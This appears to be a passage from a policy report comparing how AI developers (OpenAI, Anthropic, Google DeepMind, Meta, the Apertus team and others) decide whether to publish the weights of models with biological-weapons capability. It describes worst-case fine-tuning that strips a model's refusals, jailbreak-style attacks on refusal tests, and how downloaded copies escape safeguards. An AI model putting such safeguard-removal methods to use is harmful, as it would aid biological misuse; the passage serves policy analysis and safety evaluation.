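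A group of OpenAI employees called the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to deploy a model, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls for stronger principles and more outside accountability, such as transparent audits and perhaps making it "really hard even for staff to download the model weights". Outside audits would also help with decisions to publish weights. OpenAI's rules allow it to get opinions from independent experts, but don't require it to get them or follow them.

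### The Microsoft agreement and GPT-Rosalind

When OpenAI and Microsoft revised their partnership agreement in October 2025, they announced that OpenAI could now publish open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, but did not say what the criteria were. If the criteria set an upper limit on capability, they might prevent OpenAI from publishing the weights of its most capable models, and Microsoft would have a financial reason to enforce the limit. But the limit might have nothing to do with biology, and the companies can change the agreement whenever both want to, so the public cannot rely on it as a safety promise.

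OpenAI's treatment of GPT-Rosalind, its biology model, is better evidence of how it handles a dangerous capability. OpenAI introduced the model in April 2026 under managed access, meaning vetted users reach it through a service while the weights stay private. According to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the arrangement includes controls on users, monitoring and "the ability to narrow or revoke access as circumstances change". Eligible users include government laboratories, public-health agencies, academic groups and non-profit organisations that work on biological defence. They may not use the model to plan or carry out research that makes pathogens more harmful.

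The plan contains no promise about weights. It describes present practice and commits OpenAI to expanding access for qualified defenders. Publishing the weights would expand access, but OpenAI could no longer revoke it. Since GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would have to keep both models private to retain that control. If it published Astra for commercial reasons, it would also be publishing the biology model.

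OpenAI expects other developers to gain similar biological capabilities, and says it plans to build defences with trusted partners "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm". That is a reason to keep the weights private for now. It is less clear what OpenAI would do once comparable models were widely available, because its Preparedness Framework lets it relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if another developer has released a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

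### Google DeepMind and Gemma

Google keeps the weights of its strongest Gemini models private but publishes those of its Gemma models. A rule against all open release would contradict this practice, so Google needs a way to decide which models are safe to publish.

In the first version of its framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it wanted to guard the weights of models with critical capabilities because people who obtained them might be able to remove the safeguards. Publishing the weights would create the same risk. In the February 2025 version, it allowed the general release of a model at a critical level only after a company governance body had approved a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Publishing weights is surely a general release, so to publish the weights of a model at the biological threshold, Google would need an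 argument that held even after someone had removed the safeguards. This requirement is an implied promise, similar in effect to OpenAI's rule for High models.

Google's statements about Gemma mostly describe its practice. When it published Gemma 3 in March 2025, it said it had run special tests of whether the model could help people create harmful substances, because the model had become better at science. It concluded that the risk was low. Google added that tests of its more capable models often inform its judgement of less capable ones. If the stronger model is below the danger threshold, a weaker one probably is too. But once a Gemini model reached the threshold, Google would have to find out how far behind it the next Gemma was. The Gemma 3 tests show that Google considered the danger before publishing, but a low result for one model does not commit the company to withhold a later one.

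### What a strict reading would forbid

A strict reading takes each commitment literally and assumes that the company does not amend it first.

| Developer and case | Commitment or practice | Kind of statement | What a strict reading rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Maintain present protections or stronger ones | Implied promise | Publishing the weights, because the classifiers would not travel with them |
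| Anthropic, CB-2 | Apply equally strong protections to more uses | Implied promise | Publishing the weights, for the same reason |
| OpenAI, High | Sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment | Implied promise | Publishing, unless the safeguards work in altered copies |
| OpenAI, Critical | Halt development until adequate safeguards exist | Implied promise | Publishing, and any further development, until then |
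| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Offer access that it can narrow or revoke | Description of practice | Nothing, though publishing would end the practice |
| Google DeepMind, critical level (2025 version) | Approve a safety case before general release | Implied promise | Publishing, unless the case holds for altered copies |
| Google, Gemma 3 | Test for help with harmful substances | Description of practice | Nothing |

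On this reading, Anthropic could not publish Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Mythos 5, because it places both at CB-1. It could publish an older Claude model that falls below its thresholds. OpenAI could not publish Astra unless it had safeguards against both biological and cyber misuse that still worked after people downloaded the weights.

On these readings, a model that only speeds up an expert's work on novel agents, as in the earlier example of the virologist, can fall below every biological threshold at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In its governance framework, OpenAI puts a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest of three risk tiers. Either company could publish the weights of a model below its thresholds without breaking these commitments.

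## What developers of open models have promised

To keep a promise to withhold weights, a developer of open models has to go against its own practice, sometimes after it has announced the release, while a company that keeps its models closed can carry on as usual. Meta made such a promise in February 2025, when it wrote that it would not release a model that significantly helped someone towards a biological attack. It replaced the rule in 2026 with one that reads as more permissive. In October it published the weights of a model whose earlier, closed version it had rated as probably high-risk in chemistry and biology. The Swiss institutions behind Apertus, a fully open model, hold a safety review before each release, but they left biological weapons out of their own manual tests.

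### Meta's rule of February 2025

In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) sorted its most advanced models into three levels of risk and attached an instruction to each:

- Meta would release a model at the moderate level, which gives no significant uplift towards any of the attack scenarios its analysts had worked out.
- It would not release a model at the high level, which gives significant uplift towards a scenario but not enough for someone to carry it out.
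- It would stop developing a model at the critical level, which would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario, if it could not reduce the risk.

Meta promised that if a model was high-risk, it would limit access to a core research team and not release the model externally until it had reduced the risk to moderate. This ruled out publishing the weights, which is the fullest kind of external release. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks contain no explicit promise of this kind.

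The rule was also unusually strict about novel agents. Meta's scenario was a group with extensive resources that uses a model to "meaningfully accelerate the development of a novel biological agent". Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards such an acceleration, whereas a model that only speeds up expert work can stay below every biological threshold at Anthropic and OpenAI. The scenario would cover a well-funded laboratory that worked faster with the model, but it might not cover a virologist working alone on a small budget.

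The strength of Meta's promise depended on who applied it. Meta conceded that tests could not yet measure uplift definitively, so senior managers approved the final rating. An outsider with all the test results could not have determined which rating a model should have received.

The framework also covered only models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones. As the best closed models improve, a model that stays the same drops out of the framework's scope, although it is no less dangerous than before. Open models usually trail the best closed ones, so their developers could often have argued that the framework did not apply.

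Meta also kept some discretion at the critical level. If a model appeared to enable an attack scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other obstacles that an attacker would still face. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and test the model again, and the model could then move down to high risk. This is reasonable because each scenario describes only part of the path to an attack, but the analysts deciding which further obstacles count would already know the model's results. This matters less for whether Meta publishes weights, because it would not release a high-risk model either.

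The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, but objected that its thresholds were too narrow. For example, a model had to have all the abilities needed for an attack, so one that helped with a single important step would not count. This is a fair description of Meta's critical level but less fair to its high level, which a model could reach by significantly improving someone's performance on key tasks without making the whole attack possible. The Center also pointed out that American law did not require Meta to follow its framework.

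Meta's condition for lifting the ban, if applied honestly, would have made it very difficult to publish the weights of a high-risk model, although Meta never wrote that such weights must stay private permanently. It would release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. Its examples of the measures it uses were further training, filters against misuse, checks against sanctions lists, blocks on certain countries, and release in stages. None of these would reliably protect downloaded copies, though a staged release would give others time to prepare. Meta also listed monitoring open models after release among the problems it still had to research.

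### Zuckerberg's statements

Meta announced the framework in a post, *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, that argued mainly for open models. The company called open-sourcing AI "not optional" and essential to American leadership in technology and to national security. Although Meta promised to withhold some models, it also stated in the framework that it intended to keep releasing models openly.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sounded more cautious that summer. In a manifesto on "personal superintelligence" for everyone, he conceded that the company might have to be selective about which models it opened. Nolan (2025), who reported on the manifesto in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases. The first Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, was closed.

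By August 2026 Meta's emphasis had changed again. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again as Zuckerberg media blitz* (2026), Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay supporting American open-source AI on the day Meta launched Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop. He argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and presented Meta's open models as an answer to Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Meta also said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a much larger model.

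It is hard to hold Zuckerberg to any of this. Almost any decision is compatible with a promise to be careful, and he could believe in wide access and still withhold a particular model. The announcement about Muse Spark 1.2 is more informative because it publicly committed Meta to publishing a named model about two months before Meta did so. Unless Meta had already finished testing the model for open release, a bad result in September would have forced it to choose between following its framework and keeping a commitment that customers and politicians had noticed.

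Meta has not committed to publishing the weights of every new model, however. When it released Muse Spark 1.3, it still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### How Meta rewrote the rule in 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the company's 2025 framework. It changed the instruction for a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for a critical-risk model from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations".

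Meta has retreated less than the new headings suggest. It may still deploy a high-risk model only if its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, and it must define, implement and validate those safeguards first. In chemistry and biology, it will not deploy such a model externally without "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attack. The old rule also let Meta release a high-risk model after reducing the risk. The main change is the default. In 2025 Meta kept a high-risk model inside the company until it had reduced the risk, whereas in 2026 it expects to deploy the model and asks which safeguards are needed. Managers under pressure to launch a product will probably find it easier to approve a release under the new default.

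Some of the changes made the framework stricter. A model can now reach the critical level because of what it could do during development, for instance if someone stole it or it acted on its own. Meta also wrote that risks it cannot "adequately characterize or bound with current methods" may count as risks it cannot mitigate. This gives the company a reason to withhold a model when its tests are inconclusive, as they are likely to be for novel agents, but the clause applies only to models that would uniquely enable an attack.

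Meta also changed the baseline for deciding which outcomes belong in the framework. In 2025 it considered only outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools and resources. In the 2026 version it specified that these are the tools people would have without general-purpose AI, so an outcome stays on the list even after other companies release models that make it easier to achieve.

The biological outcomes changed little and still included the scenario in which a model accelerates work on a novel agent. A model reaches the high level if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, but Meta quantified neither "substantially" nor the earlier term "significant".

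Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk decides whether to approve a deployment. They may ask for more tests or safeguards first. The board oversees compliance in general terms. Employees can report breaches anonymously, but their reports go to Meta's internal governance staff and the same two officials. Meta involves outside experts in its tests "where appropriate", but, as at OpenAI, nobody outside the company has to agree before it publishes a model's weights.

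### What Meta requires of a model it plans to publish

The 2026 framework's provisions for open weights are more specific than anything in the 2025 version. When Meta tests safeguards for a closed model, it considers attackers who can send requests to the service and use the best-known tricks to get round its refusals. For open weights, it also considers attackers who can train the model further to change its behaviour.

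Meta also tests a model differently if it is considering publishing the weights. It gives the model extra training in the dangerous field to estimate the most that an altered copy could do, and it may test versions that never refuse. If Meta publishes the weights of a model it had kept closed, it has to update the model's published safety report, because people can do more with the weights than through the service.

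Together, these provisions imply a fairly strong promise. If a model counts as high-risk in biology before Meta adds safeguards, Meta would have to show that the risk falls to moderate, even when an attacker can retrain the model, before publishing the weights. This is close to OpenAI's condition for High models. Meta's framework also lets the company consider outside obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting access to laboratories and restricted materials.

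Meta's example of an acceptable result shows how much depends on applying the provisions for open weights properly. The example uses BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses requests for information that could help develop biological weapons. A model above the moderate level should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical set of attacks. Such a model could give unsafe answers to up to 200 of every thousand requests made without the attacks, and up to 600 of every thousand made with them.

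Those figures might be tolerable for a monitored service, but they would be a poor basis for publishing weights. Meta calls them an illustration and says it may raise them where a model's abilities or the form of deployment increase the risk, but it gives no higher figure for open weights. Under the framework, Meta is supposed to consider attackers who can retrain the model, but the example measures refusals, which those attackers could remove.

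### From Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open

Within months, Meta applied these rules to its Muse Spark models. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, judged that the first model in the family had probably reached the high-risk category in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta then added several layers of protection, found that the model reliably refused hazardous requests, and concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable for use within Meta AI, its own assistant. That conclusion applied to a closed model in a product that Meta controls. Meta later built a version that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents, and the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* found that the risk levels had not changed.

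Muse Glimmer, the small open model from August, is an easier case. Meta's system card *Muse Glimmer 30B* gives the 30-billion-parameter version a chemical and biological rating of moderate or lower. Both versions of the framework allow Meta to publish a model with that rating without special safeguards against catastrophic misuse, so if the rating is right, Meta broke no promise by releasing it.

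On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms is Muse Spark 1.2 under a new name. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the company evaluated the model for the most severe risks and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta also reported that it gave the model additional safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and that it found strong safeguards in every category it measured.

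This time Meta cited the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the framework's third name in twenty months. Meta had committed to reviewing the previous version at least once a year, and it is free to do so more often. But changing the rules this often makes it hard to check a release against the promise that applied when the company trained the model.

The rating of the first Muse Spark does not prove that version 1.2 was high-risk. Meta may have trained the later model on different data, or improved tests may have given a lower result. Still, later models in a family usually know more than earlier ones, so the April report gives reason to expect that version 1.2 also started out as high-risk. If it did, Meta needed safeguards that would still work after someone retrained the model. Additional safety training is the kind of safeguard least likely to survive retraining. In the same announcement,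 Meta invited developers to train the model further and recommended software for doing it.

Two results would settle whether Meta kept the substance of its earlier promise: the model's biological rating before any safeguards, and the rating of a copy that Meta had deliberately trained to be as dangerous as possible. Meta could say that the model met the thresholds if both ratings were low, or if a rating was high but Meta judged that the model's refusals sufficiently offset the danger. Meta referred readers of the announcement to the system card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

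Outside experts who found a serious mistake in that report would be too late to stop the release. Meta's 2026 framework allowed this, because it required a report only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which could mean after the release. Meta says the model runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so people could use it unobserved, without a data centre. A rule requiring Meta to publish the full report a month before the weights would be a small burden and would make its promise considerably more useful.

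### Why Apertus left biological weapons out

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre lead the Apertus project, which publishes its models' training data and code along with their weights. Version 1.5 has 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, both far smaller than Muse Spark Open.

According to the *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the project's safety and security lead reviews every candidate model and recommends whether to release it. Testers examine each candidate in five languages. For malicious uses, they also test a version with its refusals removed, to find out what the model could answer if it didn't refuse.

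For weapons of mass destruction, the testers imagined a moderately sophisticated attacker who asks the model how to build a weapon at home. They excluded biological weapons, because making and maintaining them requires specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons, because the parts are hard to obtain and assemble. They added that such tests matter for frontier models but are "not a primary concern for a medium-sized open-weight model". For the weapons they did test, the version without refusals produced realistic-looking instructions, but none were sufficient for assembly at home or went beyond what is already on the web.

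The argument about equipment is weak. It holds for an attacker working at home, but the testers chose to assume that attacker, and by doing so they excluded biology before testing the model. The people OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta worry about mostly have some scientific training and may well have access to a laboratory, as a university student might. The assumption is even less realistic for novel agents, because the usual scenario involves a well-equipped team.

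The argument about size is better. A 70-billion-parameter model that trails the frontier probably contains less knowledge than many models people can already download, and a publicly funded project has to decide where to spend limited time. But size is an unreliable guide to risk, because developers keep making smaller models more capable. Meta rated Muse Glimmer for chemical and biological risk even though that model has less than half as many parameters as the larger Apertus model. If the Swiss team keeps the exclusion in later versions, the exclusion will eventually be wrong, and the team would have no test of its own to detect when that happens.

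The team gave Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss civil-protection office, early access to evaluate the models' capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The laboratory is much better placed to judge biological risk than a group of computer scientists. The report's appendices record the access but not the laboratory's findings. The team also ran WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, but reported a single score for each model, so readers cannot separate the biology results from the others.

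In a table of the risks it had covered, the team marked the whole category of chemical, biological and other such weapons as "evaluated", although its manual tests had excluded biological weapons. The team disclosed the exclusion and explained its reasons in the text, but not in the table. This disclosure is useful because anyone who disagrees with the reasoning can test the models and search the public training data for hazardous material.

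People who download Apertus from the project's page must first accept an acceptable-use policy, and the team can send them updates through the same channel. Neither measure gives the team control over the downloaded copies, and the permissive licence lets people pass the weights on to others who haven't accepted the policy.

### Mistral, xAI, Nvidia and the Chinese developers

Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, and so implicitly promised not to publish the weights of a model whose risks they consider intolerable. The refusal rate that Mistral reports for Mistral Large 4 is not evidence that the company has kept this promise, because a refusal rate does not measure a model's knowledge of biology.

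Elon Musk's xAI has published older Grok models after newer ones replaced them. It released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when Grok 4 was already its main model. Such a delay can improve safety, because a year of use through a service might reveal a dangerous ability before anyone can download the model. The delay helps only if the company looks for such abilities and is willing to cancel the release if it finds one. Under xAI's August 2025 rule, which measured only refusals, finding a dangerous ability would not have been a reason to cancel.

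Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models, has a framework that lists biological weapons among the dangers of frontier AI. The company plans at first to give only essential staff access to the weights of a model with frontier capabilities. This promise covers the period before release, so Nvidia could keep it and still publish the weights afterwards.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made voluntary safety commitments through a national industry alliance. These included testing their models for safety and being more transparent about them. A promise to test is useful, particularly from developers whose models have so many derivatives, but it does not by itself commit a company to any particular response if a test finds a problem.

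The most detailed Chinese proposal is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, which publishes open models itself, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It covers biological misuse. Its red lines mark risks that no developer should accept, and its lower yellow lines serve as early warnings. This structure resembles Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and shows that Chinese researchers have thought about the problem much as Western ones have. The framework does not bind Moonshot, Xiaomi or any other company that has not adopted it.

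Moonshot did not sign the Seoul commitments, but it might still withhold a model that its own tests showed to be dangerous. A Chinese company might also give its government private assurances. But outsiders cannot rely on intentions or assurances they have never seen.

### Meta and Apertus on four questions

Meta has a more elaborate policy than the Apertus team, whose model is more open than Meta's. Neither developer now has a rule that, regardless of safeguards, forbids publishing the weights of a model that could help create a novel biological agent.

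| Question | Meta | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a safety framework? | Yes, since February 2025; Meta has renamed it twice | A charter for the models' behaviour and a safety review before each release |
| Does it name biological weapons? | Yes, both known and novel agents | The review names them but excludes them from the manual tests |
| Will the developer withhold weights? | In 2025, yes for high-risk models until the risk was moderate; in the 2026 version, yes unless safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | It decides case by case, on the safety lead's recommendation |
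| Does the latest documentation report a biological test? | Muse Glimmer has a rating of moderate or lower; Meta reports that Muse Spark Open met its release thresholds | One combined score for hazardous knowledge, and early access for Spiez Laboratory |

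## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion model on 5 August 2025. It first trained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology. It reported that this copy was still slightly less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, its threshold for helping novices make known agents. It concluded that gpt-oss was also below High and that publishing it would add little to what other open models could already do. The weak point in this argument is o3's rating, because o3 was close to High and outsiders can't check the rating without the scores a model needs to reach the threshold, which OpenAI has not published.

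### Testing an altered copy

Developers of earlier open models often judged how dangerous a release was by how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that this measures only the version the developer ships. In their tests, the shipped gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply, and then trained further in biology, scored higher than human experts.

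Worst-case fine-tuning can reveal such abilities before release. The developer fine-tunes a private copy of the model as a capable attacker might, then tests what it can do. If that copy stays below the danger threshold, the developer has some reason to think that other people's versions will too.

However, the altered copy gives only a lower limit on what the model can do. How close that limit is to the true maximum depends on how hard the developer tried and whether someone later finds a better method.

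### The attacker, the comparisons and the reviewers

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good equipment for training models, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could retrain it substantially. OpenAI made one altered copy for biology and another for cybersecurity, and published neither. It did not test AI self-improvement, the third category in its safety framework, because gpt-oss was far below the High level there. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3.

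For biology, OpenAI compared the altered copy with a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what people might get from a closed model by tricking it. OpenAI also tested three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. It did not retrain them, so their results probably understate what altered copies could do.

Three outside reviewers examined the method: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks; and Daniel Kang, an independent expert. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11. The changes included a new test of laboratory troubleshooting and more training in finding mistakes in written procedures for experiments.

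METR (2025), one of the reviewers, made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR counts two of its six proposals for additional tests or checks as implemented. It did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its account of the review, and METR removed one reference to an early draft of the study at OpenAI's request. METR says it did not change its conclusions.

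### The biological results

The altered copy did best on questions that required knowledge and worst on finding mistakes in experiments. The table shows both expert scores where OpenAI gives two.

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss compared with experts | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% (experts' most common answers); 63% (80th-percentile expert) | Between the two | About one point apart |
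| ProtocolQA, on errors in published protocols | 54% (consensus of experts); 42% (median expert) | Below both | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below | Below |

The sources disagree about which model did better on the test of tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how. Wallace and colleagues put the altered gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 in their text, but OpenAI names o3 as the best performer in the model card, and Zhang gives o3 a lead of 1.2 points. The order hardly matters, because the margins of error on some of the tests are several points wide. On this test, an open model that anyone could download was about as good as one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. Zhang notes that the best models came within five points of the 80% expert score.

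SecureBio also ran four tests of its own, on which the altered copy scored about the same as o3 on average. It scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a web browser. After a wider assessment that included manual testing, SecureBio judged the altered copy less reliable and less thorough than o3. "Slightly below o3" is therefore a fair summary of all the evidence.

### The argument for release

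OpenAI had two arguments for publishing gpt-oss. The first was that the altered copy was less capable than o3, which was below High, so the copy must be below High too. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and reached that conclusion. The second argument was that open models of similar ability already existed, so gpt-oss would not significantly advance what people could do with open models in biology.

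Under OpenAI's framework, the argument from o3 would have been enough by itself, because the special safeguards for High models do not apply below that level. But the argument depends on o3's rating being correct. If o3 was really High, a slightly less capable model might be High as well.

The comparison with other open models is fairly convincing, and it does not depend on that rating. On most tests, at least one other open model scored close to gpt-oss, even though OpenAI had not retrained those models. The clearest exception was TroubleshootingBench, where both the original and the altered gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models.

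The comparison also depended on its timing. DeepSeek's model was the strongest open competitor when SecureBio began its assessment, and the altered gpt-oss was somewhat better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out before OpenAI had finished, and their results largely closed the gap. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, criticises OpenAI's approach for relying on "a moving target" and on internal rules without external oversight. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, warning that a series of releases could gradually bring open models to High or Critical without any single release making an obvious difference. They recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk.

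### How close o3 was to High

METR describes o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold. The model had scored above the experts on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA. A slightly better result on that test might have changed o3's rating, and with it the case for publishing gpt-oss.

An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated how well models performed, so OpenAI corrected it and tested the models again. Outside reviewers also recommended dropping the test from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same information. It was the only test in the original set on which o3 did not beat the experts. On the new test, TroubleshootingBench, o3 also scored below the experts. This gives OpenAI's position some independent support, although the expert score on that test comes from only twelve scientists.

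The rating also depends on which expert score OpenAI uses for comparison. On the tacit knowledge test, o3 scored above the 80th-percentile expert's 63% but below the 80% scored by the experts' most common answers. METR evidently used the lower figure when it counted three tests on which o3 beat the experts. A company that used the higher figure would count two and could describe the same model as further from the threshold.

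METR asked OpenAI to publish its criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it makes a "holistic" judgement from test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, which should mean that it set them before seeing the results. This would help prevent it from changing the thresholds to suit a launch. But OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them, so METR could not confirm that they had done this.

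Less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that it treated as High. The line between acceptable and dangerous therefore lay somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in the same year. OpenAI may well have been right to judge o3 acceptable, but its published evidence does not establish this.

### Written tests and real help

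OpenAI's High threshold concerns what novices could do with a model's answers, but the company's tests measure how well models answer questions. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests as harmless substitutes for key steps in making a biological threat. None of the tests measured whether novices with gpt-oss did better in a laboratory than novices without it.

This could have led OpenAI to overestimate the danger. Good answers may not be enough for a beginner without laboratory skills. Because gpt-oss handles only text, it also cannot help diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph.

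The tests could also have led OpenAI to underestimate how much gpt-oss could help novices, because the company compared the models with scientists who have doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience. A model that finds fewer mistakes than a good scientist may still find far more than a novice would. The altered gpt-oss scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA, but a beginner might have scored close to zero, so the result is weak evidence that the model could not help one. This objection seems more serious than the doubts about particular tests, since it applies to OpenAI's whole practice of using expert scores to judge help for novices.

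In its published case for releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI also said little about novel agents. It considered whether the altered copy reached High but did not separately discuss Critical, the level that covers such agents. The most relevant evidence is probably from one of SecureBio's four tests, which has 70 biology questions that only a few specialists in the world could answer. gpt-oss was very unlikely to be Critical, since it is a general-purpose model that failed to match experts at troubleshooting.

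### What outsiders could add later

Wallace and colleagues concede that they may not have found the limit of what gpt-oss could do. They had limited specialist training data and used simple software tools. OpenAI probably knew more about training such models than most attackers did in 2025, but attackers have unlimited time and can use whatever methods researchers publish later.

The results give some reason to think the model had only modest room left to improve. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively before altering it, and most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and from web browsing. Having the model answer a question many times and taking its most common answer did not help further. But the results also imply that attackers might get much of the benefit without a million-dollar budget. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions with the safety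 training removed appeared after the release.

METR points out a larger gap. OpenAI assumed that an attacker would have to retrain gpt-oss themselves, but a well-funded biology start-up might retrain it thoroughly for legitimate research and publish the new weights, which an attacker could then download for free. OpenAI excluded this possibility from the study, although its licence allows companies to retrain the model and publish the result.

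The question has become less important for gpt-oss itself. By late 2026 people could download much stronger general models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an attacker with better methods would probably start with one of those. The question matters more for future releases, because a developer that copies OpenAI's test would also copy its assumptions about who might retrain the model.

### Greenblatt's estimate

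Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assessed the release soon after OpenAI published its results. He thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that, in retrospect, gpt-oss-120b would meet OpenAI's High threshold for biological and similar weapons. For o3 he put the chance at 35%. If gpt-oss-120b could be High only when o3 was too, these figures imply about a 71% chance that it would be High if OpenAI had misjudged o3 (0.25 ÷ 0.35). On his estimates, the altered model's lower scores would therefore be weak evidence that it was below the threshold if the rating of o3 was wrong.

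Greenblatt thought the tests strongly suggested that gpt-oss was not much better than existing open models, but he did not think they ruled out High capability. He considered the absolute risk more important than the comparison, because developers that judge themselves only against one another can all become less careful. He estimated that the release would add perhaps 2,000 expected deaths from bioterrorism.

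He still tentatively supported the release, because he expected it to help safety researchers, including those at Redwood, and to prevent more deaths than it caused over the longer term. His position depends on weighing an uncertain number of deaths from misuse against an even more uncertain benefit from research. Someone who accepted his estimate of the harm but was more doubtful about the research would conclude that OpenAI should have kept the weights private.

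A commenter replied that gpt-oss posed almost no risk because OpenAI had optimised it for well-known tests, it did worse on unfamiliar ones, and it often invented facts. OpenAI's own results support the last point, as gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% of short factual questions in a test without web access. Such errors would hinder a novice most, although web access reduces them. Greenblatt agreed that the model might be much less capable than its scores suggested, but noted that other open models had probably also been optimised for tests.

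### Whether anyone has repeated the test

OpenAI does not appear to have published a larger open model since gpt-oss-120b. A user was still asking for a successor to it after GPT-5.5 came out, in the OpenAI forum thread *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, but this is only weak evidence that none existed.

OpenAI would find it harder to justify releasing a successor to gpt-oss in the same way. In 2025 it could compare gpt-oss with o3, a strong closed model that it had placed below High. It now treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, so a new open model that scored slightly below them could easily be High as well. OpenAI could still use o3 for comparison, but the new model would probably outperform it.

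Other developers have adopted parts of the method. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. Meta comes closest because its 2026 framework requires the extra training, but its announcement of Muse Spark Open included no biological score for a retrained copy.

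## How capable published models already are in biology

Published models now answer practical questions about dangerous pathogens better than most of the experts who have taken the same tests. They have probably overtaken, in general ability, the first closed models that Anthropic and OpenAI placed under special biological safeguards in 2025. It is much less clear that this knowledge helps anyone in a laboratory. In the one randomised laboratory trial with novices, access to AI models made no significant difference to the main outcome. There is very little evidence on whether published models could help create a novel agent.

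### Thirteen open models on four tests

Reflection, an American start-up, ran four tests of biological knowledge on its model Beam and twelve other open models. The twelve came from American and Chinese developers and included Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the older gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the main results from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Test | Questions | Subject | Expert reference | Best open model | Beam |
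|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | Routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 48.5% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | Advanced research problems, answered in free text | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 37.9% |
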